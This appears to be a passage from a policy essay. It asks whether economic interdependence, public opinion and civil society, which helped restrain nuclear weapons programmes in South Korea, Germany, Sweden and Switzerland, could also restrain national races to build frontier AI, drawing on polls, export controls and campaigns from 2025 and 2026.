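South Korea's foreign policy experts are more cautious than its voters. Early in 2024 CSIS, a Washington research centre, surveyed officials, scholars and business people, and found that 34 per cent supported a national bomb and 53 per cent opposed it. Opponents worried most about sanctions and damage to the country's reputation. But about half of those who were opposed or unsure said they would support a bomb if the United States adopted an "America First" policy and reduced its commitments. Their reasons for restraint were largely economic, as Solingen would expect, but many would have abandoned restraint if the country became less secure.

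Trump's return has partly met that condition, and South Korean policy has not changed. This is some evidence for Solingen's argument, since exports equal about two-fifths of the country's output and its nuclear power stations run on imported uranium. It is not yet strong evidence, because the alliance is still in place.

South Korea's talk of building a bomb brought it firmer US protection, whether or not President Yoon Suk Yeol meant it as a bargaining move. In January 2023 Yoon said that the country might acquire its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. That April, he and President Biden set up a group to consult on US nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT.

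South Korea's technical position is changing faster than its policy. After a summit between President Lee Jae Myung and Trump in October 2025, South Korea began to pursue nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. The United States also agreed to support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, although it had spent much of the 1970s trying to keep reprocessing out of the country. All this is lawful, but the safeguards rules let a state withdraw submarine fuel from normal inspection, and an enrichment plant would add to South Korea's latent capability to build nuclear weapons.

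This is consistent with the coalition explanation, which expects exporters' governments to avoid alarming their foreign partners, because the most important partner approved. But a later government could now build a bomb more quickly. The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026) reports a survey of 1,207 US adults in which 58 per cent supported the submarines but 71 per cent opposed South Korean nuclear weapons. That opposition makes American sanctions against a South Korean bomb more plausible, though India escaped lasting penalties after its nuclear tests.

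The greatest risk to South Korean restraint may be a Japanese decision to acquire nuclear weapons. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) describes a US survey suggesting that support for a bomb in either country could rise quickly if the other acquired one first. This would fit an explanation based on norms if people had been following the example of a similar democracy. It would also fit one based on security, since the two countries distrust each other despite sharing an ally.

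### Germany looks for another protector

Germany renounced nuclear weapons in the NPT and again in the 1990 treaty that allowed it to reunite. It relies on protection from the United States, which keeps nuclear bombs at the Büchel air base for German aircraft to deliver in a war. Chancellor Friedrich Merz rejects a German bomb, but he is also seeking protection from France because of doubts about the United States.

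In March 2026 France and Germany created a panel to develop shared plans for nuclear deterrence. The Trump administration seemed to approve, judging by a senior Pentagon official's comments (Höller, *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans*, 2026). In July Merz announced that Germany would take part in a French nuclear exercise late in the year (B.T., *Merz*, 2026). Also in July, a nuclear-capable French Rafale jet visited the Nörvenich air base near Cologne (Höller, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe*, 2026). Britain had already promised Germany a dialogue on nuclear issues in a treaty of July 2025.

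These are actual policy changes, but none gives Germany a nuclear weapon or a say in using one. The French president alone decides whether to use France's arsenal. Germans can now doubt a French president's promise to protect them, as de Gaulle doubted the American promise to protect France.

The security explanation explains well why Germany is looking for another protector, but less clearly why the government prefers a French promise to a weapon of its own. Germany has an enrichment plant at Gronau, and it plans to have Europe's strongest conventional armed forces by 2039, according to the South China Morning Post's *France and Germany reach nuclear deal as Europe builds up defences* (2026). Money and skill are therefore not the main obstacles.

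Public opinion may be one reason Germany has not built its own bomb. In a Forsa poll in March 2025, about three in ten Germans wanted a national bomb and nearly two-thirds opposed it. German leaders also have to consider how Russia would react during the years before a bomb was ready, the danger Debs and Monteiro emphasise. Both considerations favour renunciation, and it would be possible to tell which was stronger only if Germany lost its American and French protection.

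### Sweden inside a nuclear alliance

When Sweden ratified the NPT in 1970, it was neutral and campaigned for disarmament. In March 2024 it joined NATO, an alliance that relies on nuclear deterrence. ICDS's *Sweden in Turbulent Times* (2026) points out that Sweden had already built up many security agreements with other countries, which made the change less abrupt than it looks. Some Swedes now speak approvingly of the old weapons programme, but no action has followed.

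Swedish policy has moved towards involvement with other countries' nuclear weapons. The government announcement *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon* (Regeringskansliet, 2026) confirmed that Swedish Gripen fighters would join NATO's annual nuclear exercise that October. The government has said it sees no need for nuclear weapons on Swedish soil in peacetime. The public seems to agree. A poll reported in Аргументы и Факты's *Более 60% шведов не хотят размещения иностранного ядерного оружия в стране* (2026) found that more than 60 per cent of Swedes opposed hosting foreign nuclear weapons.

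In August the Russian ambassador in Stockholm, Sergei Belyaev, claimed that Sweden and France had set up a working group on French nuclear doctrine. He added that France might later base nuclear-capable aircraft or missiles in Sweden, as Колиниченко reported in *Посол России* (2026). The ambassador had an interest in alarming Swedish voters, so the second claim deserves little weight without other evidence. A week later Macron visited Sweden, and the two governments announced in Regeringskansliet's *Sverige och Frankrike fördjupar försvarssamarbetet* (2026) that they would deepen their defence cooperation.

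The Swedish case suggests that people can reject a national bomb much more firmly than they reject ties to other countries' nuclear arsenals. Distance from those arsenals was a large part of the national image that Rosengren describes. The government gave up much of that distance within about two years of the invasion of Ukraine, but it has not sought a bomb of its own. Security explains both choices, because a state that can join an alliance has less need of its own arsenal. A norm against acquiring the bomb would explain the decision not to seek one equally well, but the broader commitment to disarmament weakened under the threat.

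Sweden would also need a long time to build a bomb. It has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, and in 2012 it sent its last few kilograms of separated plutonium to the United States.

### Switzerland and the treaty banning nuclear weapons

Switzerland has no ally to rely on, although NATO members surround most of it. Its current debate is about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which since 2021 has banned its members from having nuclear weapons or helping others to have them. Switzerland voted for the text in 2017, and in 2018 parliament told the government to sign and ratify it, according to the FDFA's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)*, a foreign ministry summary. The government declined to do so in 2018 and 2019, and again in March 2024. It based the last refusal partly on recent security developments in Europe and elsewhere, according to the Swiss Federal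 Council's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2024).

The Swiss government has kept its own renunciation of nuclear weapons but gave a security reason for refusing the treaty's stronger norm. Switzerland produces no material for a bomb, has removed its highly enriched uranium and keeps its plutonium abroad, according to the Ban Monitor, which tracks compliance with the treaty. In 2018 an official working group noted that Switzerland might need help from nuclear-armed states if it were attacked, and that joining the treaty would prevent it from openly relying on their nuclear weapons for protection.

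Campaigners responded with a popular initiative to write membership into the constitution, which they submitted in December 2025 with 105,674 valid signatures. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative* (2026), the government recommended on 1 April 2026 that voters reject the initiative, calling membership "a purely symbolic act" that would make cooperation with important partners harder. Parliament must consider the initiative before the national vote.

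The Swiss initiative to join the nuclear weapons ban treaty starts with about 70 per cent support and majorities in every party, according to a Demoscope survey reported in blue News' *Swiss population clearly says yes to nuclear weapons ban*. But on 27 September 2026, 70.15 per cent of voters and all 26 cantons rejected a different initiative, which would have barred Switzerland from cooperating with a military alliance except when an attack had begun or was being prepared. Xinhua's *Les Suisses rejettent une initiative pour une définition constitutionnelle plus stricte* (2026) quotes the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, insisting that the result was not a vote against neutrality. Voters had declined to restrict their government's choices on defence, as they did in 1962 and 1963. If opponents of the ban treaty can present it as a similar restriction, support for joining may fall.

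Most Swiss tell pollsters they want a stronger commitment against nuclear weapons, and most South Koreans say they want their country to have them, but neither government's policy matches its public's view. Opinion polls are therefore a poor guide to what either government will do soon.

### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran belonged to the NPT and had no nuclear weapons, while North Korea had left the treaty, built an arsenal and had not been attacked. Supporters of national nuclear arsenals can cite this contrast. Opponents can reply that Iran's nuclear work helped to provoke its enemies, so a state that starts a programme may be attacked before it finishes. That risk is lower for South Korea or Germany, because the United States is their ally and is unlikely to attack them.

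There is little sign so far that the war changed policy in the four countries. South Korean support for a bomb six months later was within the range of earlier polls. The Swiss government's April decision repeated its 2024 position. Germany and France created their panel within days of the first attacks, but Merz had called in February 2025, a year before the war, for talks with France and Britain on nuclear protection.

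The NPT's review conferences are a poor guide to whether restraint will last. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, but no member left the treaty as a result. A government that decided to build a bomb openly would have to give notice of withdrawal and name the extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests. South Korea, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland have not given such notice.

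## Would economically integrated states forgo a race for frontier AI?

In the 1970s, South Korea's nuclear weapons programme endangered the foreign loans, fuel and markets that its growth depended on. Frontier AI looks much more attractive to South Korean business. In 2025 the telecommunications company SK Telecom led a consortium that trained a large national model with government support, according to the project database in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security. The country also has an AI model for shipbuilding, one of its main export industries. Solingen's argument that outward-looking coalitions avoid nuclear weapons may therefore not hold for AI, because companies that a weapons programme would hurt expect to benefit from AI models.

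Nobody seems to have applied Solingen's theory to AI, so extending it to AI restraint is a new and untested inference from the nuclear cases. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The review's categories are the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and safety regulation. None covers the domestic interests that want or oppose a technology. The nearest argument from trade is in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* argues that AI will bring countries together if the United States and its partners build it jointly, which is a reason to build more AI rather than hold back.

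### What a bomb costs a trading state, and what AI costs it

Solingen's outward-looking coalitions had several reasons to dislike a bomb programme, and only some of them carry over to AI.

| Cost to the coalition | Bomb programme | Frontier AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors and lenders take fright | Yes, because they expect sanctions or a crisis | Mostly no, because AI attracts investment |
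| Suppliers withhold technology | Yes, under export laws and agreements among suppliers | Yes for China; other countries fear it |
| Neighbours feel threatened | Yes, and they may arm in response | Little sign of it outside the rivalry between the United States and China |
| The programme takes money from other uses | Yes, with almost no economic return | Yes, and far more money, but it may increase growth |
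| It strengthens state bodies that resist reform | Usually | Only if state bodies run it |

The difference in investment is probably the most important. Solingen's coalitions saw little benefit in a nuclear option, but they do see a benefit in AI. Private investment in US AI companies and projects reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index (cited in Woodward and Rogoyski 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). A finance minister who wants foreign capital has reason to welcome an AI programme, and the scientists, managers and skilled workers in these coalitions may expect jobs from it.

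Neighbours could become alarmed if they came to see frontier models as weapons. Hatz describes a proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to attack the infrastructure AI depends on. A trading state would have much to lose from such a confrontation. But smaller countries' programmes have so far attracted more partners than opponents. In June 2026 Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

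Cost is a more serious obstacle to developing frontier AI than it was to building a few simple bombs. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual unit for frontier work in 2026, at $3 billion to $5 billion and its power needs at 130 to 180 megawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, or about 2 per cent of South Korea's annual output. The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. A state that enters the race therefore has to keep raising its spending, although private investors may pay for much of it.

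Whether an AI programme strengthens the coalition's political opponents depends on who runs it. In Saudi Arabia, a state company, HUMAIN, runs the programme, and it could become the kind of protected enterprise that economic reformers usually want to shrink. In South Korea, SK Telecom bought the chips itself, and its partners included a games company and a chip start-up. A reforming government could support that project without building a large state bureaucracy.

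### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a government expects a frontier AI programme to add 2 per cent to national income after costs, but fears that its partners may respond by cutting off its access to chips, cloud services and markets, which would cost it 10 per cent of national income. The expected loss is 10 per cent multiplied by the chance of a cut-off. This exceeds the 2 per cent gain only if that chance is above 20 per cent, so a smaller risk would not deter the government.

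A bomb brings in no such income. Suppose ministers value its protection and prestige at 0.5 per cent of national income and the programme costs 0.3 per cent, leaving a net benefit of 0.2 per cent. If a cut-off would again cost 10 per cent, a risk of more than 2 per cent is enough to deter them. The AI programme is worth pursuing at up to ten times that risk.

But few governments have to choose between building a frontier model and having no advanced AI. Suppose that renting foreign models would add 1.5 per cent to national income. Building a frontier model would then add only another 0.5 per cent, so a cut-off risk above 5 per cent would now deter the government. The option of buying access therefore makes AI somewhat more like nuclear weapons, because it removes most of the reason to build.

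A coalition may also care more about its own members than about national income. If exporters bore most of the loss and one subsidised company received most of the gain, exporters might oppose the programme even if the risk were lower still.

### Why buying access might be enough

Swiss electricity companies abandoned their country's own reactor design in the 1960s because American reactors were cheaper. Cheap foreign models could likewise lead countries to abandon national AI programmes without any government choosing restraint. Running an existing model on a country's own computers costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, and adapting one to a national language costs less than $10 million. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points in capability would justify the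 cost of an all-out race. She thinks Europe should build smaller, more efficient models instead (Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it even easier to stay out of the race. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, argues that such models have regularly caught up with the frontier within months. On this view, every state except the leaders can get the AI it needs for strategic purposes without developing a frontier model. Unlike a buyer of reactor fuel, who needed new deliveries for decades, a government that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer stops publishing new ones.

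However, the catching up may not continue. oiip itself says it depends on a contest between companies protecting their best models and others trying to copy them more cheaply. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading closed models in general ability, but British and American government testers found it was still clearly behind them at cyberattacks. An open model may satisfy a state that wants AI mainly for office work, but may not be enough for one that fears hackers with better tools.

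### When buyers lose access too

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser in Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July.

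The order affected countries that had bought American AI and built no rival. In the nuclear cases, a state could usually keep its fuel and loans by giving up the weapons option, but staying out of the AI race gave no such protection in June 2026. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) had already warned governments that a seller might raise prices or suspend service without notice, and the order showed that the seller's own government could force it to do so.

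This changes the invented calculation. Suppose a country that only buys AI has an 8 per cent chance of losing access, and one that builds it has a 12 per cent chance. Building then adds 4 percentage points of risk, for an expected loss of 0.4 per cent of national income, which is less than the 0.5 per cent that building adds to income. A national model might also reduce the damage of a cut-off from 10 per cent of income to 6. The expected loss would then be 0.72 per cent for the country that builds and 0.8 per cent for the one that buys, so building would lower the expected loss as well as raise income.

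Politicians' reactions fit this reasoning. Nolan reports that former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that if others control the infrastructure, they can unplug it. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national security. None of the politicians Nolan quotes proposed holding back.

The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier AI may lead to similar duplication, because allies can never fully trust assurances of access.

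Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the European fears are overblown, because the June order was a hasty response to one security problem and the United States has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than shutting off its most profitable companies. This is plausible, but the EU asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models that summer and did not get even an informal promise. Governments have a reason to build their own frontier AI as long as they believe that another cut-off is possible.

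### Restraint, or lack of means?

A state shows restraint only if it could train a frontier model and decides not to. Almost no country outside the United States and China could train one. Those two have about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, and Woodward and Rogoyski find no other state credibly on course to build such models independently. The fact that Switzerland and Japan have no frontier model is therefore no better evidence of restraint than the fact that a country without uranium or reactors has no bomb.

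The direction of policy is more informative, and governments are pursuing more AI. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Governments started 41 of them in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024. About 40 per cent of the model projects now train a model from scratch, and CNAS attributes the increase to fear of losing foreign suppliers. All of these models are far behind the frontier. Other projects adapt a foreign model, as Egypt does with one from the Chinese company Alibaba, and have little to do with a frontier race.

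**The Gulf states.** The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has also agreed with the United States on a five-gigawatt AI campus, and in return accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. This is the clearest evidence that control of chips can change a trading state's policy. But the United States used that control to obtain loyalty, and the Emirates' AI programme grew as a result. Saudi Arabia, which plans to spend more than $100 billion, has also aligned itself with American rules. Both countries are imperfect tests of Solingen's argument, because oil revenue lets their governments finance large state projects without relying on exporters or foreign lenders.

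The South Korean government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. SK Telecom's model has 519 billion parameters, the values that a model learns in training, and its developers said it should reduce reliance on foreign models. They used at most 1,536 chips, while a standard frontier cluster has about 65 times as many. South Korea is therefore trying to catch up despite having too little computing power, rather than choosing to stay behind. It is the strongest counterexample to a simple extension of Solingen's theory to AI, because its AI programme has the support of the kind of export-based coalition that she credits with nuclear restraint.

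**Japan.** Japan and the Emirates together account for nearly two-thirds of the investment governments have disclosed for such projects, though CNAS warns that these totals mix early announcements with money already spent. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's approach as selective, developing some models and computing capacity to fall back on while remaining part of international supply chains. Of these cases, Japan comes closest to a rich trading state choosing not to race. But its motive seems to be saving money, and it might try to build frontier models if they became cheaper or foreign supplies became less reliable.

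France has the EU's most credible AI developer, Mistral, though its models trailed American ones in June 2026. France has also worked with the United Arab Emirates and India on shared infrastructure, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026). After the June order, President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. De Gaulle made a similar argument about American nuclear protection, and in both cases doubt about an ally encouraged France to develop the technology itself.

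The EU's wider plans offer some evidence that trade can hold governments back. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a package to attract €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and software over ten years. Only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, said that pressure from Washington had led the Commission to weaken its rules on buying European. If she is right, dependence on the United States limited a policy of self-reliance, much as Solingen would expect. But the weakened rules concern which suppliers European governments must use, and the package still supports more AI development.

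Switzerland trained its own open model, Apertus, from scratch. Apertus is less capable than frontier models, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with a model from the American company Meta. CNAS presents the project as a trade of capability for domestic control, but there is no sign that Switzerland could have pursued a frontier programme and chose not to.

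All these programmes still depend heavily on American technology. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that partners in the US government's AI export programme can decide how to configure and regulate their systems, but the underlying chips, models and cloud services remain under American control. The United States could therefore probably stop most of these countries from reaching the frontier, though so far it has tried to sell them more of its technology.

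### The United States and China

The United States and China lead the race for frontier AI and are also the world's largest trading nations, which seems to refute the idea that trade produces restraint. Solingen's theory excludes the first five nuclear powers, so an AI version might likewise exclude the United States and China but still apply to countries such as South Korea or France. That would remove the counterexamples, but the theory would then not cover the two countries whose restraint would matter most.

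In the United States, the outward-looking interests are part of the race. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a commercial reason to oppose export controls, which block foreign customers. Slowing down would not help them commercially, because they gain by having the best model to sell. The government's stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*.

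China, a large trading state, lost access to some technology in October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the aim as slowing China's progress. Chinese companies later produced some of the strongest open models in the world. In 2025 the Trump administration relaxed the controls on Nvidia's chips, reasoning that a shortage would only help Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. India's large market may have protected it in a similar way after its nuclear tests.

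However, the Chinese case is not a fair test of whether a threat can produce restraint, because the United States did not offer to restore the chip supply if China stopped training frontier models. China would have suffered the penalty whether or not it raced, so it had strong reason to develop its own chips.

### What would make access depend on restraint

The nuclear mechanism worked because suppliers attached conditions to reactors and fuel. Under a similar rule for AI, suppliers would promise chips, cloud services and finished models to countries that did not train frontier models, and withhold them from countries that did. A country that only bought AI would then face almost no risk of a cut-off. If a country that trained frontier models faced a 90 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent of its income, its expected loss would be 9 per cent, far more than the 2 per cent that the hypothetical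 programme was worth. Exporters and banks would therefore have a reason to oppose a national frontier programme, as Swiss reactor companies had a reason to support the NPT.

Some proposals come close to asking states to forgo a race for frontier AI. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), in which member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together restrict essential inputs to countries outside the agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement as the counterpart of the NPT. Both would use access to chips as leverage, as suppliers once used access to reactor fuel, but O'Keefe's proposal asks members only to develop frontier AI safely, not to forgo developing it.

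The United States briefly had rules that it could have adapted for this purpose. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies received preferential access to chips, countries under an arms embargo received almost none, and the rest faced limits on the computing power they could import. The rules also controlled exports of the most advanced closed models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A country's tier depended on how far the United States trusted it, not on whether that country was training frontier models. The Trump administration cancelled the rules in May 2025 before most of them took effect.

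A restraint rule would need the main suppliers to cooperate. If the United States withheld chips and models while China offered its own, a trading state could switch suppliers and keep its policy. The European Union has shown that it won't follow American controls automatically. It joined Pax Silica, the US-led alliance on AI supply chains, in June 2026, but France had blocked membership until Paris received informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American restrictions on chip exports.

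The suppliers would probably have to accept limits themselves. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to research by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz cites. An AI rule that let the United States and China race while everyone else abstained would invite the same objection. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that a restraint agreement could start with those two countries, each of which would then bring in its allies. In that case the great powers would have to choose restraint first, for reasons outside Solingen's theory, and trade would mainly help to keep other countries compliant.

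Controlling chips may also be less effective than controlling nuclear fuel. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to smuggling, poor enforcement and more efficient algorithms, and argues that people will find a way around any single point of control. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a country could train an equally capable model after two years with an eighth as much. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore allow much more capable models each year unless governments kept lowering it, whereas the amount of plutonium in a simple bomb has changed little since 1945.

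## Could national identity, public opinion and civil society restrain frontier AI?

A women's federation, churches, trade unions and academics, rather than business, led the opposition to a Swedish bomb, and the question split the governing party. Voters and campaigners might therefore restrain frontier AI even if exporters and banks welcome it. They may start from a stronger position than the Swedish campaigners did, since opponents of the bomb were at first a minority, while 64 per cent of Americans thought in September 2026 that AI was developing too fast.

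### What Americans tell pollsters

That figure comes from a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans gave this answer. Only 8 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important government aim. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. President Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage, but many voters rank competing with China below safety and jobs.

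People who think AI is moving too fast may not want development to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Surveys that ask about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, find support for stronger measures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), 64 per cent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which more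 than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

The institute published its poll alongside its own call for a ban, and its question was easy to agree with. Few people would say that a company should build something uncontrollable, and those figures do not show how many would accept waiting if it meant slower medical progress or a Chinese lead. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not support this, because the 95 per cent who did not back the status quo must include people with no opinion and people who want a regulated race. AP-NORC's more neutral question is better evidence, but it shows only that most Americans want a slower pace.

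AI is also far from the top of voters' concerns. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), taken at the November midterm elections, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left only about three in ten for all other issues combined. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. A politician can safely ignore a large majority if few of its members will change their vote over the issue, as South Korean governments have done with the majority who want the country to have its own nuclear weapons.

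Voters who care most about AI have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Either party could try to win these voters by promising limits, but so far neither has persuaded many of them.

### Signatures, protests and data centres

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, later counted more than 50,000 signatures.

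The range of signatories is more impressive than the number, and it makes the appeal hard to dismiss as the work of one party. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

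But signing takes little effort, and street protest has stayed small. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises demonstrations in several countries. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. In a photo caption, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes people with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety as "a small group". The American campaign has mostly well-known names and sympathetic poll answers, whereas the Swedish campaign could draw on unions and churches that already had members in every town.

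Opposition to data centres is probably the strongest popular movement against AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a poll in which 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community, and Ortutay and Sanders found that data centres had become prominent in major election races. A data centre usually needs local permits and a grid connection, which gives residents something definite to oppose. Companies need data centres to train frontier models, so enough refusals would slow the companies down.

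However, people can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills, water use or noise without having any view on superintelligence. A company can deal with these complaints by paying more for power, choosing another town or building abroad, for example in the United Arab Emirates. Local opposition would restrain frontier AI only if it reduced the total computing power available, not just the number of suitable sites near houses.

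### The mathematicians' protest

On 11 September 2026, 25 mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because mathematicians want understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it.

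An earlier statement, the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, set out principles for mathematics as it adapts to AI. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* reports more than 2,100 signatures and an endorsement from the International Mathematical Union. Rodrigo Ochigame, one of the declaration's organisers, said that people with different points of view had worked on the text for several months before agreeing on the main points (Leiden University, 2026).

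These mathematicians were mainly defending their own field against a particular use of AI. Their protest could still affect what companies build, because prestige is one of the rewards for building AI, as it once was for testing a nuclear bomb. A proof of a famous conjecture impresses investors, recruits and politicians partly because mathematicians say it is impressive. If mathematicians stopped saying so, companies would lose some of that prestige. But Columbia News notes that the AI industry regards theorem-proving as a step towards more general reasoning, so companies would still have a reason to continue.

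### What Swedish campaigners had on their side

Swedish opponents of the bomb had allies inside the governing party, a parliament that had to approve the programme, and years in which to campaign. American opponents of frontier AI have far fewer allies in the governing party, a legislature with much less control over development, and much less time.

Republican voters are divided about AI, but there is less sign of a split within the government. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. There has been some disagreement about how far to go. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled the signing of an order on frontier AI in May 2026 because he disliked the text, and later signed a revised version without a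 ceremony. Even that version provided only for voluntary collaboration with the companies. Bannon and Beck have large audiences but no organisation within the government comparable to the women's federation that Inga Thorsson led in Sweden's governing party.

The lack of a single public decision is a bigger obstacle. In Sweden, deadlock favoured the bomb's opponents. American companies can carry on while Congress is deadlocked, because they pay for training runs with their own revenue and their investors' money. To stop them by law, opponents would need a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. If the president vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each house.

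AI companies would also lose much more by waiting than supporters of the Swedish bomb, who lost little. Leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company that waited two years by itself would probably lose its place among them. Campaigners do have one advantage over the Swedes of 1956, because most of the public already wants a slower pace. They need less time to persuade people but still need time to organise them.

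Congress could require companies to ask for permission, which would give opponents an agency to lobby and decisions to challenge in court, which they now lack. In an essay of November 2026, Amodei proposed letting the government block a model's training or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Two months earlier, the political scientist Dave Karpf had raised the question of who should decide in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to leaving the pace to an industry in which Amodei's own company is winning.

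### Pride, fear and the race with China

Hymans argues that leaders seek the bomb when they both fear a rival and believe their nation can stand up to it. Official American language about AI is full of pride. The government's strategy, examined at the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee hearing *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), is titled "Winning the Race". Explaining why he had cancelled the order in May, Trump said, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody." Basu observes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

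Such remarks do not establish that he is an oppositional nationalist, since people also speak of winning when they compete within a community. Only a full count of his speeches by Hymans's method could show how often he places the United States and China in the same community. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is some evidence that he sees the two countries that way.

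Chinese official language would be even harder to score. The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, which suggests pride. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Chinese leaders also often speak of a shared future for humanity. Each use of that phrase would lower China's opposition score, but they apply it to many subjects, so it may be weak evidence of how they see the United States.

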